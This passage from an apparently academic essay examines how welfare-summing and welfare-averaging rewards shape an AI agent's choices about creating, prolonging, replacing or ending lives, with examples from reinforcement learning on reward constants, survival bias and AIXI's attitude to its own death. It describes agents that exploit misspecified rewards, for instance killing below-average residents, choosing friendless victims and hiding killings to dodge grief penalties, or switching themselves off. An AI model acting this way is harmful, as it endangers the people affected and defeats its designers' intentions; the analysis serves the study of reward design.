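Nebel also denies that Harsanyi's result shows there is such a thing as a sum of wellbeing. Ranking people by the logarithm of their height gives the same order in inches and in metres, but it doesn't follow that people have a property called the logarithm of their height. Temperature is a closer comparison. If two rooms are both at 2 °C, adding the readings gives the rooms' combined distance from the freezing point of water, which is 4 degrees, but not a total temperature of 4 °C. Similarly, Σ(w − z) is the combined distance of welfare levels from whatever level the designer has called zero.

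Philosophers have proposed several welfare levels as the zero point. According to Greaves, the total view usually sets zero at the level where life becomes worth living. Nebel lists other candidates, including the value of never existing, the value that lives approach as they get arbitrarily short, and the value of the worst life in any of the outcomes under consideration. The last of these would make an agent's choices depend on irrelevant options. In the four-resident example, it sets z at 2, so Keep and End tie. If the agent is given a fifth option that leaves somebody at 0, z falls to 0 and Keep ranks ahead of End, even if the agent would never take the new option.

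Nebel argues that the zero point for welfare should follow from an account of what adding welfare means, not just be a level we pick and call zero. Lengths can be added because comparisons between rods joined end to end obey certain axioms, two of which are problematic for welfare. Independence requires that if rod A is at least as long as rod B, then A joined to a third rod C is at least as long as B joined to C. The Archimedean axiom rules out infinite differences in length, so enough short rods joined together are always longer than one long rod.

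Nebel tests four ways of joining things that have welfare against the axioms.

We could interpret adding welfare as joining stretches of life, so that the sum of your welfare and mine is the value of one long life that starts with a stretch as good as your whole life and continues with one as good as mine. Independence then makes the order of the stretches irrelevant, though many people think a life that improves is better than one that declines. The Archimedean axiom implies that for any wonderful life, however long, a long enough life that is barely worth living would be better. Summing rewards over time steps has the same implications. With discounting, the sum even favours the declining life, because good years count for more when they come first.

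One proposal explains amounts of welfare by joining populations side by side, since two good lives seem to contain more welfare than one. This requires some property of the population to grow when lives are added. If the property is how good the population is, the proposal assumes the total view, which egalitarians reject. If it is how much welfare the population contains, the proposal is circular. If it is how well off the people are, it needn't grow with numbers, because a small group with excellent lives can be better off than a huge group with mediocre ones.

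One proposal treats total welfare as the value to a single person of living every life in turn. It is doubtful whether one person could do this without memories connecting the lives. The proposal also implies that anyone with a good life should want to live the same life again, as many times as possible.

Another proposal is that adding welfare means joining facts with "and". The facts joined are basic ones that are good for you in themselves, such as the fact that you are happy now. If a combination creates a new good, such as a life that forms a satisfying whole, that good counts as another basic fact. Nebel thinks this proposal avoids the earlier objections, but it requires that any collection of goods from any number of people could be matched by equally good, independent facts about one person. He doubts that a reasonable theory of welfare would guarantee this.

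Nebel concludes only that we cannot assume sums of welfare are meaningful, not that they are meaningless. An agent designer can write w − z into a reward whether or not a true sum exists. Nebel allows that someone who already knew how to rank all outcomes would not need to know what the numbers in the formula represent. But a designer usually chooses the formula because they don't have that ranking, so it matters whether there is a reason to choose one z over another.

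### Constants in reinforcement learning

Adding a constant to a reward is an old problem in reinforcement learning too. If a task never ends, adding c to the reward at every step adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

to the return of every policy. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, every policy gains 100 and the best one stays best. If an episode ends after T steps, the gain is only c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is about 9.6 for ten steps and 63 for a hundred. The terminal state keeps its reward of 0 and doesn't receive the constant.

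Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 per step until it finds the way out. Without discounting, leaving after 20 steps scores −20 and wandering for 200 steps scores −200. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes these scores to +20 and +200, so the robot now does better by wandering. A resident's death is like the robot's exit, because a dead resident contributes 0 whatever z is.

The effect also depends on whether the designer adds the constant to the total or to each person's welfare. In the four-resident example, subtracting 24 from the total and subtracting 6 from each resident's welfare both bring Keep to 0. Subtracting 24 from the total gives Add 5, Improve 2, Keep 0 and End −2. Subtracting 6 from each resident's welfare gives End 4, Improve 2, Keep 0 and Add −1, so Add and End swap places while Improve still ranks above Keep. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the total doesn't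 change the agent's choices about population, but adding one to each person's welfare can.

### The sign of the reward and the agent's own end

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied how AIXI treats its own death. AIXI is a mathematical model of a generally intelligent agent that can learn any computable environment, though no real computer could run it. The probabilities in its model of the world can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises return, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state with reward 0 forever, so the agent behaves as if death had a value of zero even though nobody specified that value.

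The next two theorems concern a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If no reward is negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. This is because death has a value of 0, which is worse than some alternative in the first case and better than every alternative in the second. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 keeps the differences between them the same, but changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

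Martin and colleagues point out that adding a constant would be harmless if the designer included an explicit death state and added the same constant to its reward. They also suggest using the effect as a safety measure, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

The two theorems don't directly apply to an agent that has to learn about its environment. AIXI never observes its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. In the limit, it becomes certain that it will survive the actions it takes, whatever the true risk.

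### Survival bias in imitation learning

Later experiments showed the same effect in systems that people use. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that each step came from an expert's demonstration rather than from the agent. The agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. Researchers had been using several formulas to turn D into a reward, and these formulas give zero reward at different values of D.

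*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sign of the reward can therefore affect how long an agent keeps an episode going. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so each extra step can only add to the return and the agent has a reason to continue. The reward log D is never positive, which gives the agent a reason to stop early.

In one example of survival bias, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the −log(1 − D) formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second and almost nothing for going back to state 1. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert exactly earns about 0.77. Going back once and repeating the first move before heading to the goal earns about 1.06, so the agent can outscore the expert by taking longer to reach the goal.

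One remedy has been to let the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving that reward at 0. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this turns a finite task into an endless one.

The problem also occurs outside imitation. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied a simulated pendulum that was penalized at each step for leaning and for effort. When they ended the episode as soon as the pendulum leaned too far, training could settle on controller settings that drove it over the limit to avoid further penalties. Adding an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step before the end, removed this false solution. Many standard tasks already included such a bonus, but Hämäläinen and colleagues felt that earlier work had not stressed the danger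 enough.

To separate the effect of the reward's sign from anything learned by imitation, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, gave some agents a constant reward at every step, which contained no information about the expert, and compared them with agents trained by imitation. They used five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent only has to reach a goal, and in DoorKey it must first find a key and unlock a door. The other three can also end in failure. The agent fails in GoToDoor if it opens any of the four doors other than the red one, in RedBlueDoors if it opens the blue door before the red one, and in DistShift if it touches lava.

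| Reward at each step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, positive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant, negative | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned, always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned, with learned terminal reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Learned, either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

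The percentages are success rates. In Empty, agents given a constant negative reward solved the task every time without any information from the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. In GoToDoor, agents given the same reward learned to open the nearest door, which was sometimes the red one. Agents with always-positive rewards continued until the time limit even when they had learned from the expert.

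The reward in the last row, log D − log(1 − D), is positive when a step looks more like the expert's than the agent's and negative when it looks more like the agent's. Jena and colleagues call this reward neutral, but it still has a zero point, at D = 0.5. It worked best in their tests, which used three training runs per method and only tasks where the agent should finish quickly. But the best zero point depends on the task. Kostrikov and colleagues had found a weakness in a reward of the same form on tasks where the agent should survive. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell an unskilled agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode.

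Even implementations of the same imitation method can be biased in opposite directions. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Two implementations prolonged episodes in both tests, so they matched the expert in the +1 test but did worse than random in the −1 test. A third ended episodes early, so it succeeded in the −1 test and failed in the +1 test. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could easily have mistaken an implementation's bias for successful learning.

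### Where the parallel stops

In all of these experiments, the agent lengthens or shortens only its own episode, for example by circling in a maze. Person-steps are time steps in other people's lives, so when a constant pushes an agent towards fewer of them, other people die sooner or are never born.

The mistake is also harder to notice. Jena and colleagues could see that something was wrong because their agents reached the maze's goal 0 per cent of the time. A population has no agreed correct size to test against. An agent that adds a fifth resident at z = 2, or kills the fourth at z = 5, has maximised its reward exactly as specified. A time limit also capped the harm in the mazes, but an agent that gains from extra lives can keep creating them until resources run out.

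The remedy of Kostrikov and colleagues does not transfer easily either. Their discriminator learns the value of an episode's end from how experts finish. The equivalent for z would be to learn the value of a person's absence from the life-and-death decisions of doctors, parents or governments. Those decisions also reflect grief, cost, law and religious duty, so they would raise the same difficulty as survey answers about when life is worth living.

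A utilitarian agent can face both kinds of ending at once. Suppose z is 7, so Keep scores −4 at every step, and the agent's only alternative is to switch itself off and receive no more reward. It would switch itself off, even though the residents would live on exactly as before. A designer could prevent this by adding 10 to the total at each step, which makes Keep worth 6. The constant gives the agent a reason to keep running, but the agent still counts each resident's life as w − 7.

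## Total welfare: incentives to create, prolong and replace lives

A reward that adds up w − z over everyone alive implements the total view. Once the designer has fixed z, the agent gets the same reward for a point of welfare above z whether it comes from improving a life, lengthening one or starting a new one. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to value new lives this way, but there are good arguments for the total view, and avoiding its least welcome results creates other problems for rival views.

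### The case for counting every good life

Suppose a group of people leaves Earth and settles on a distant planet. They have lost contact with Earth and can't affect it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) argue in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that the colonists shouldn't need to find out how many people live on Earth, or how well they live, to make an important decision about the colony's future. The total view has the same implication, because anyone whose life is the same under two options adds the same amount to each option's total welfare.

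An average lacks this property, as another of their examples shows. A parent can spend some resources on a disabled child, which gives the parent a lifetime welfare of 6 and the child 5. Or the parent can have a second child and spend the resources on that one, which gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. Suppose the average also includes Euclid, who is long dead. If his life was worth 4, the average is higher when the parent helps the first child (5 against 4). If it was worth −10, the average is higher with a second child (1/2 against 1/3). It seems absurd that the parent's decision should depend on how well Euclid's life went. The total is 1 point higher with a second child, whatever Euclid's welfare was.

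Because of this independence, an agent that runs one hospital can compare its options by looking only at the people they affect, without estimating the welfare of everyone else who has ever lived.

In this example, the total view implies that the first child should be left at a neutral level so that another child can exist, which Blackorby and colleagues say contradicts many people's moral intuition. They favour a version that subtracts a fixed amount from total welfare for each life. The agent in the four-resident example makes the same choice at z = 0 by adding a newcomer instead of helping the worst-off resident.

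Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, thinks our intuitions undervalue people who don't exist yet. In his example, Jon and Mary have two children and ask a friend whether to have a third, who would have a good life but would leave the parents slightly worse off. The friend advises against it, and most people would find that reasonable. They have the child anyway. Twenty years later, the friend says at dinner, in front of their daughter Sally, that it would have been better if she had never been born. Most people would find this unreasonable and offensive, although it makes the same judgment as the earlier advice. Huemer concludes that we are biased in favour of people who already exist. Part of the offence surely comes from saying this in front of Sally, though, and that doesn't show the remark is false.

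### When the agent adds, prolongs or ends a life

If a decision affects only one individual, the choice of an agent with a summed reward depends only on V, the discounted sum of w − z over the time steps of life that the decision would add or remove. The agent creates a life if V is positive over the whole life, and prolongs a life if V is positive over the rest of it. If V is negative, the agent prevents or ends the life.

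V depends on the future course of a life, so a bad day alone does not make the agent end it. Suppose a patient faces ten weeks at 3 points below zero, followed by twenty weeks at 2 points above. Without discounting, V is −30 + 40 = 10, and the agent keeps the patient alive. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, V is about 4.3, and the agent still does so. With a factor of 0.9, V is about −13.4, so the agent ends the patient's life during an illness that the patient would have been glad to survive. Blackorby and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in population ethics, where a principle that ranks outcomes one period at a time can imply that people whose lives are worth living should be killed. They therefore apply their principles only to complete lifetimes.

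V also leaves out what the patient wants, except insofar as getting it raises w. An agent that maximises V would keep a patient alive against their will if w were one point above zero, and would end the life of a patient who wanted to go on living if w were one point below.

### Sharing a fixed stock of resources

So far we have assumed that adding a person doesn't lower anyone else's welfare. In practice people share food, land and energy, so adding people eventually makes everyone poorer. A simple model shows when an agent that maximises total welfare would stop adding people.

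Suppose N people share R units of resources equally, and someone who consumes c units has a welfare of ln c, the natural logarithm of c. Each doubling of consumption then adds about 0.69 points, however rich the person already is. The total is

T(N) = N × (ln(R/N) − z)

A life is neutral when ln c = z, which means consumption c is eᶻ units. That is 1 unit if z is 0 and 2 units if z is ln 2 (about 0.69).

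One more person adds their own welfare above zero, ln(R/N) − z. But their share has to come from the others. Each of the N others loses about 1/N points, which adds up to a loss of 1 point. The agent therefore keeps adding people until a newcomer's welfare above zero is exactly 1. Setting the derivative of T to zero gives the same answer:

ln(R/N) − z − 1 = 0, so R/N = e × eᶻ

The total peaks when each person consumes e (about 2.72) times the neutral amount. The table shows the results for R = 1000.

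| People | Units each | Total at z = 0 | Total at z = ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 230 | 161 |
| 184 | 5.43 | 311 | 184 |
| 368 | 2.72 | 368 | 113 |
| 500 | 2 | 347 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | −693 |

Doubling neutral consumption from 1 unit to 2 halves the best population, from 368 to 184. Two people who disagree only about whether a life needs one unit or two to be worth living would therefore want populations that differ by a factor of two.

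If R doubles in this model, the population that maximizes total welfare also doubles, and each person still consumes e times the neutral amount. An agent that could adjust the population freely would therefore use all economic growth to support more people, without making anyone richer. The multiple e depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility, and the model leaves out the fact that people produce things as well as consume them. But even under these assumptions, the agent doesn't fill the world with people whose welfare is barely above zero.

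### The Repugnant Conclusion, premise by premise

Without a limit on resources, such a world can have the higher total. Ten billion people with excellent lives, each worth 100, have a total welfare of one trillion. A population of more than 100 trillion people whose lives are each worth 0.01 has a higher total, so the total view ranks it as better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the general claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

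Rejecting the total view does not remove the difficulty, because other premises that seem harmless lead to the same conclusion. Huemer presents a simplified version of Parfit's argument that uses three possible worlds.

| World | Who lives there | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
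| Z | The same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The first premise is that a world gets better if everyone already in it gains and the only other change is that people with lives worth living are added. This implies that A+ is better than A. Huemer supports the premise by pointing out that everyone who would live in either world has reason to prefer A+, because the original million each gain a point and the newcomers would rather have a life at 1 than none.

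The second premise is that if two worlds have the same number of people, the one with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and a more equal distribution is better. This makes Z better than A+. To deny the premise, you would have to think that equality makes things worse, which hardly anyone does.

The third premise is that "better than" is transitive, so if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. Huemer defends this with the money pump argument. Someone who prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with and less money.

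Together, the premises imply that Z is better than A. With enough newcomers in the middle world, everyone's welfare in the last world can be as close to zero as you like.

The average view rejects the first premise, because the newcomers lower the average from 100 to 2. Subtracting an amount from total welfare for each life can also make A+ worse than A. One could also object that the argument seems to raise the original million from 100 to 101, which they would welcome, and then lower them to 3, which they would resist. Huemer would answer that he is comparing possible worlds, not describing events. But an agent that moved from A to A+ and then to Z would take 98 points of welfare from each of a million people who had never agreed to it.

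Huemer also gives reasons to distrust the feeling that Z must be worse than A. People may ask themselves which world they would rather live in, which ignores how many others get to live. They are also bad at adding up small amounts. Most people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. If our imagination fails with paper, it may also fail with trillions of slightly good lives. This weakens the intuition against Z but doesn't show that Z is better. To accept the first premise, we also have to judge an enormous number of lives at 1, so if our intuitions about such lives are unreliable, that premise becomes less convincing too.

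### What life near zero is like

How bad world Z seems depends on what a life just above zero contains. Parfit sometimes pictured it as nothing but "muzak and potatoes". In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), Tännsjö suggests that lives in Z may be like ordinary lives, whose ups and downs leave a small positive balance. He credits the idea first to John Mackie and later to Jesper Ryberg, who wrote *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?* (1996). Huemer attributes to Ryberg and Tännsjö the view that even privileged people in prosperous societies typically have lives only barely worth living, which would mean that people in world Z live about as well as they do.

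Tännsjö tests the intuition by imagining ten billion blue whales, each of which lives for eighty years without hunger or worry and has 1,000 units of happiness over its lifetime. He compares them with a vastly larger number of people who are asleep for a third of their lives, anxious or grieving for another third and quite happy for the rest, and who end up with one unit each. The whales correspond to world A and the people to world Z, but it isn't obvious that the whales' world is better. Tännsjö concludes that people who recoil from Z are often reacting to something else, such as the loss of great music or the presence of intense suffering.

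Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, doubts that ordinary lives are so close to zero. If they were, a serious setback would push them below it. But a keen golfer who loses an arm may still have a life worth living, even if new interests don't make up for the loss. Tännsjö replies that disabled people have told him their lives became different but no worse once they had adapted. That may often be true, but Petersen taught philosophy to mentally ill people at a day centre for a year, and everyone he talked to there said their lives were much worse than before they fell ill but still worth living. Both his evidence and Tännsjö's are anecdotal.

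Petersen also finds an ambiguity in "barely worth living". It can mean that each day is just above zero, so that a long life adds up to a large total, or that the total for the whole life is just above zero. The second meaning is the relevant one for a summed reward, which counts each life by its total. A person who lives 30,000 days at 0.01 above zero contributes 300, as much as 60 excellent days if each of those contributes 5. Ordinary people might therefore have many days near zero without having lives near zero.

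Even if Tännsjö is right about ordinary lives, we still have to compare A and Z. Petersen reports that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius asks us to suppose that everyone alive today is only just above zero. We could then either create a huge number of further people at that level or keep the population as it is and make everyone's life excellent. Arrhenius thinks the second option is obviously better. Petersen isn't sure. He compares the choice to one between giving your father a drug that would make him very happy for another fifty years and having a child whose life would be like yours.

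Placing ordinary lives near zero makes world Z easier to accept, because people there live much as we do, but it also makes our own lives count for little. Tännsjö allows that many ordinary lives may be worth not living, and an agent that maximised the total would have a reason to end those lives. But most of the survey estimates that Dupret and Plant collected put the neutral point below 3 out of 10. If these estimates are right, someone who rates their life at 7 is far above zero, and the people in Z would be much worse off than that person.

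In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) think that the field has spent too much effort avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. The 29 signatories, who include Tännsjö, Greaves and Broome, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They take no position on whether the conclusion is true, and their reasons for agreeing differ. Some distrust intuitions about large numbers. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning before we have decided how to rank populations. They also report that Parfit, in a 2017 paper, called part of his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because we can't reject strong arguments merely by saying that their conclusions are implausible.

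They also argue that a theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion without ever recommending anything repugnant in practice, because the enormous population may be impossible. The resource model partly supports this. At z = 0, a hundred people with 10 units each have a total welfare of 230. Matching that with people at welfare 0.01 would take about 23,000 of them and more than 23 times the resources, so an agent with 1,000 units could never do it. The statement's arguments allow a designer to consider the total view but don't give a reason to prefer it.

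### Replacing one resident with another

Even in a small population, a summed reward makes the agent indifferent between keeping a person alive and substituting an equally happy one. Philosophers call this replaceability. If the agent painlessly ends the life of a resident at 8 and creates a new resident who will live at 8 for as long as the first would have, the total stays the same.

A small difference in welfare turns the agent's indifference into a preference. Suppose the agent in the four-resident example has another option, Replace, which ends the life of the resident at 2 and brings in the newcomer at 5. The welfare levels are then 8, 8, 6 and 5, for a total of 27. Improve, which raises the resident from 2 to 4, gives a total of 26. Since both options leave four people alive, the agent prefers Replace to Improve wherever the designer sets the zero point. For any z between 2 and 5,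 the agent also prefers Replace to Keep, Add and End.

The usual reply is that killing has side effects. Other people grieve and fear that they will be next, and the victim's plans go unfulfilled. In the example, Improve would be better than Replace if fear and grief lowered the other residents' total welfare by more than 1 point. For real people, the losses would usually be much larger. An agent that counted them properly would rarely find it worthwhile to kill anyone who has a family and plans for the future.

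The reply fails when the side effects are small or short-lived. They don't protect a hermit whom nobody misses, or somebody whose death the agent can pass off as natural. Even strong grief may not deter the agent if the gain from replacement lasts longer. If the others lose a total of 10 points over a year, and the newcomer is 3 points a year better off than the old resident for twenty years, the agent gains 50 points by killing. A designer who adds a penalty for grief may teach the agent to choose friendless victims and hide the killings, because both reduce the penalty.

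Lost plans are a more promising objection because they harm the victim directly. On the view that welfare consists in getting what you want, a person who dies with a book half written is worse off even if nobody finds the manuscript. But a summed reward lets the newcomer's successes make up for that loss, so the total goes up if the newcomer finishes two books.

Replacement probably bothers most people because it treats the victim as a container for welfare. Tännsjö, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, says only that we ought to produce the better world if we can do so without violating constraints such as the one against killing innocent beings. A summed reward contains no such constraint. A fixed penalty for each new life would break the tie between keeping a person and replacing them, but the reward would still favor replacement if the newcomer were happy enough.

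### Digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a human baby takes nine months to produce, while an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of the newest version. They expect economic pressure to favor such replacement, since a newer mind may earn more on the same hardware. The result could be an enormous number of short lives. A summed reward doesn't penalize this if each replacement is at least as happy as its predecessor, because it counts the welfare at each step regardless of whose it is.

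Low running costs could make copying even more attractive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would give 120 months of life instead of one.

The resource model shows how far an agent might take this. Suppose a human needs 1 unit for a neutral life and a digital mind needs only 0.1. The best level of consumption is e times the neutral amount for both, so 1,000 units can support 368 humans or 3,679 digital minds, each with a welfare of 1 above zero. The agent therefore gives everything to the digital minds. If it had to share resources between them and existing humans, it would cut each human's share to about 0.27 units, where a small increase does as much good for a human as for a digital mind. That share puts the human's welfare below zero, so total welfare would be higher without the human.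 Shulman and Bostrom reach the same result for a simple utilitarian, on whose view we ought to transfer all resources to such minds and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them.

They don't recommend this. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. On the total view, the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best option. If digital minds make the world vastly richer, the compromise may also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything. It is sensible for people who disagree about ethics or want to guard against being wrong. But an agent that maximises total welfare would still take the humans' 0.01 per cent, so the compromise requires some constraint on the agent besides maximising the total.

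Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary". A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that they define the term for individuals but give ease of copying as their first example, even though copying enlarges a group without making any member better at using resources. The distinction matters to someone who thinks that one being's large claim should outweigh many small ones, but it makes no difference when welfare is simply added up.

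The designer also has to decide what counts as one more individual. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or the same person running twice. A reward that adds a term for every running program counts the copy as a new person. And because person-steps measure clock time, an agent can collect a thousand times the reward by running a thousand minds at a thousandth of the speed. This takes roughly the same computing power as running one mind at full speed, and the minds together have no more experience. Shulman and Bostrom favour counting time as the minds experience it, which removes that incentive.

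This all assumes that digital minds can have welfare. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have argued that some existing systems may already have it. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) replies that the leading versions of the main theories of wellbeing don't imply that they do. In *Aggregation, trade-offs, and uncertainties in AI wellbeing*, Kim (2025) asks how to combine human and AI welfare if both exist. Counting them equally risks letting huge numbers of AI systems outweigh all human interests, but a ban on trading human welfare for AI gains may give AI welfare too little weight. Kim prefers to discount AI welfare according to how uncertain we are that it exists, that it will last, and that the same individual persists. Kim also finds that people's intuitions about cases like the Repugnant Conclusion depend on whether the individuals are humans or AI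 systems, and suggests that species may itself matter morally.

In the resource model, a discount on the welfare of digital minds can protect humans, but a fixed discount can fail if digital minds become cheaper to run. Suppose the agent multiplies the welfare of each digital mind by 0.05, and a unit of resources then does half as much good for digital minds as for humans. The agent creates humans. If the cost of running a digital mind falls by a factor of ten, the same unit does five times as much good for digital minds, and the agent moves all the resources back to them. To prevent this, the discount would have to grow as copies became cheaper or more numerous, even though a fall in the price of hardware is not evidence about whether a program can be happy.

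## Average welfare: incentives to prevent births and remove the worst off

On the average view, the best outcome is the one with the highest welfare per individual. A thousand copies of a contented program have the same average welfare as one copy, so an agent that maximises average welfare has no reason to start the other 999. The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because it gives no weight to population size itself. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, quote the philosopher Kalle Grill, who thinks averaging is appealing because it values how well future people do collectively, "where it does not matter how many they are at any particular time".

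Averaging also removes the reward for crowding. In the resource model, an agent that maximises total welfare with z = 0 stops at 368 people. Each additional person lowers the average, so an agent that maximises average welfare stops at one person, who has all 1,000 units. One person could not keep an economy going, so a realistic optimum would be higher. But wherever extra people make the others poorer, this agent has a reason to reduce the population.

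### The four residents, averaged

In the four-resident example, average welfare is 22/3 ≈ 7.33 under End, 26/4 = 6.5 under Improve, 24/4 = 6 under Keep and 29/5 = 5.8 under Add. Subtracting z from everyone's welfare lowers all four averages by z, so their order doesn't depend on z. An averaged reward therefore leads the agent to kill the resident whose welfare is 2 wherever the designer puts the zero, whereas a summed reward did so only when z was above 4.

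The general rule is short. If n people have a mean welfare of m,

adding someone at w changes the mean by (w − m)/(n + 1)

removing someone at w changes the mean by (m − w)/(n − 1)

The agent gains by creating anyone whose welfare is above the mean and by removing anyone whose welfare is below it, whether or not that person's life is good for them. It would have to help the worst-off resident a great deal to score as well as it would by killing them. Improve would have to raise that resident's welfare from 2 to 7.33, the mean of the other three, to match End.

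The agent also has no reason to stop after one death. Removing the resident at 2 raises the mean to 7.33, which puts the resident at 6, previously exactly average, below the mean. Removing that resident too raises it to 8. If everyone's welfare differed slightly, the agent would gain from each further removal until only the best-off individual was left. Grief and fear among the survivors would slow this down, but no more reliably than under a total-welfare reward.

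### Three averages over time

These scores describe a single moment. When lives extend over time, "average welfare" can mean at least three things: the average welfare of those alive at some moment, the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, or the sum of the momentary averages over time.

To compare them, suppose the example lasts ten steps and these are the residents' whole lives. The newcomer arrives and the improvement happens at the start, while End kills the resident at 2 after five steps.

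| What the reward measures | Keep | Add | Improve | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over those alive at the last step | 6 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.33 |
| Average lifetime welfare, z = 0 | 60 | 58 | 65 | 57.5 |
| Average lifetime welfare, z = 5 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 13.75 |
| Sum of the averages at each step, z = 0 | 60 | 58 | 65 | 66.7 |

All of these measures rank Add below Keep, so they discourage creating someone at welfare level 5, but they differ on killing. A momentary average excludes the resident after death, which raises the average for the remaining steps. The lifetime average still includes the dead resident, whose lifetime welfare at z = 0 is 10 instead of 20, so the killing lowers the average from 60 to 57.5.

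A designer can make each step's reward the mean welfare of those alive with one line of code. The agent then maximises the sum of momentary averages and gains reward by ending below-average lives. To reward a lifetime average instead, the designer would have to keep records on the dead and give the reward once all the lives were over. Grill rejects the sum of momentary averages. It implies that it would be better if people with good but below-average lives died sooner, which he calls "an inversion of the desired relationship between individual well-being and population value".

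The lifetime average also discourages replacing people, unlike the total and the momentary averages. If the agent replaces a resident after five of ten steps, and both people have welfare 8 per step, one lifetime worth 80 becomes two worth 40 each, and the lifetime average falls. However, the lifetime average is biased against short lives. A newcomer who would live for five steps at 9 has a lifetime welfare of 45, below the residents' average of 60, so the agent prevents the birth even though the newcomer would be better off at every step than anyone else.

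### Where the zero point comes back

A designer can average welfare over a non-empty group at one moment without choosing a zero point z, but averages over time need one.

Lifetime welfare is a sum of w − z over the steps of a life, so z determines whether further steps raise it. At z = 5, the second half of the worst-off resident's life is worth −15, so End scores 13.75 and Keep scores 10. As long as the same people exist either way, the lifetime average is their total divided by a constant, so prolonging or ending a life raises the average exactly when it raises the total.

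A sum of momentary averages needs a zero point for a different reason, which is that the agent may leave nobody alive. The average of no numbers is 0/0. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, set empty worlds aside because the average view doesn't rank them. A program has to return some number, and programmers commonly guard against division by zero by returning 0. An empty step then scores the same as a step with average welfare z. If people would otherwise live for T steps at an average of m, the agent compares

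survival: T × (m − z), extinction: 0

and favours survival only if m is above z. The four residents have a mean of 6, so at z = 5 each step of their survival earns 1, and at z = 7 it costs 1. If the designer averages raw scores from 0 to 10 without subtracting anything, the same line of code sets z at 0, and the agent prefers a world of people in agony at 0.1 to an empty one.

When the agent can also remove people one at a time, it does better at z = 7 by keeping the two residents at 8, which earns 1 per step, than by causing extinction. It would leave nobody alive only if even the best-off person were below z. However, the agent gains nothing from keeping more people alive at the same welfare, since one person at 8 for a thousand steps earns the same return as a billion people at 8 for a thousand steps. A designer could set the value of an empty step at −100 to rule out extinction, but then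 the agent would rather keep one person in agony than let the world become empty.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

Suppose ten people each have a lifetime welfare of 10, measured from the zero point, and one of two policies will go ahead. One policy leads to the birth of a person at −1, whose life is bad for them. The other leads to the birth of ten people at 5, whose lives are good. The averages are

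(10 × 10 − 1)/11 = 9 and (10 × 10 + 10 × 5)/20 = 7.5

so the average view favours the policy that creates the bad life. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, a name that comes from Gustaf Arrhenius. Greaves defines it as the claim that it is sometimes better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare to the same starting population. The ten newcomers need not even be so many. Three people at 5 already lower the average to 8.85.

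If the agent had the option of adding nobody, it would choose that, because both policies lower the average. The Sadistic Conclusion matters when adding people is unavoidable, as it usually is for anyone advising on health or family policy.

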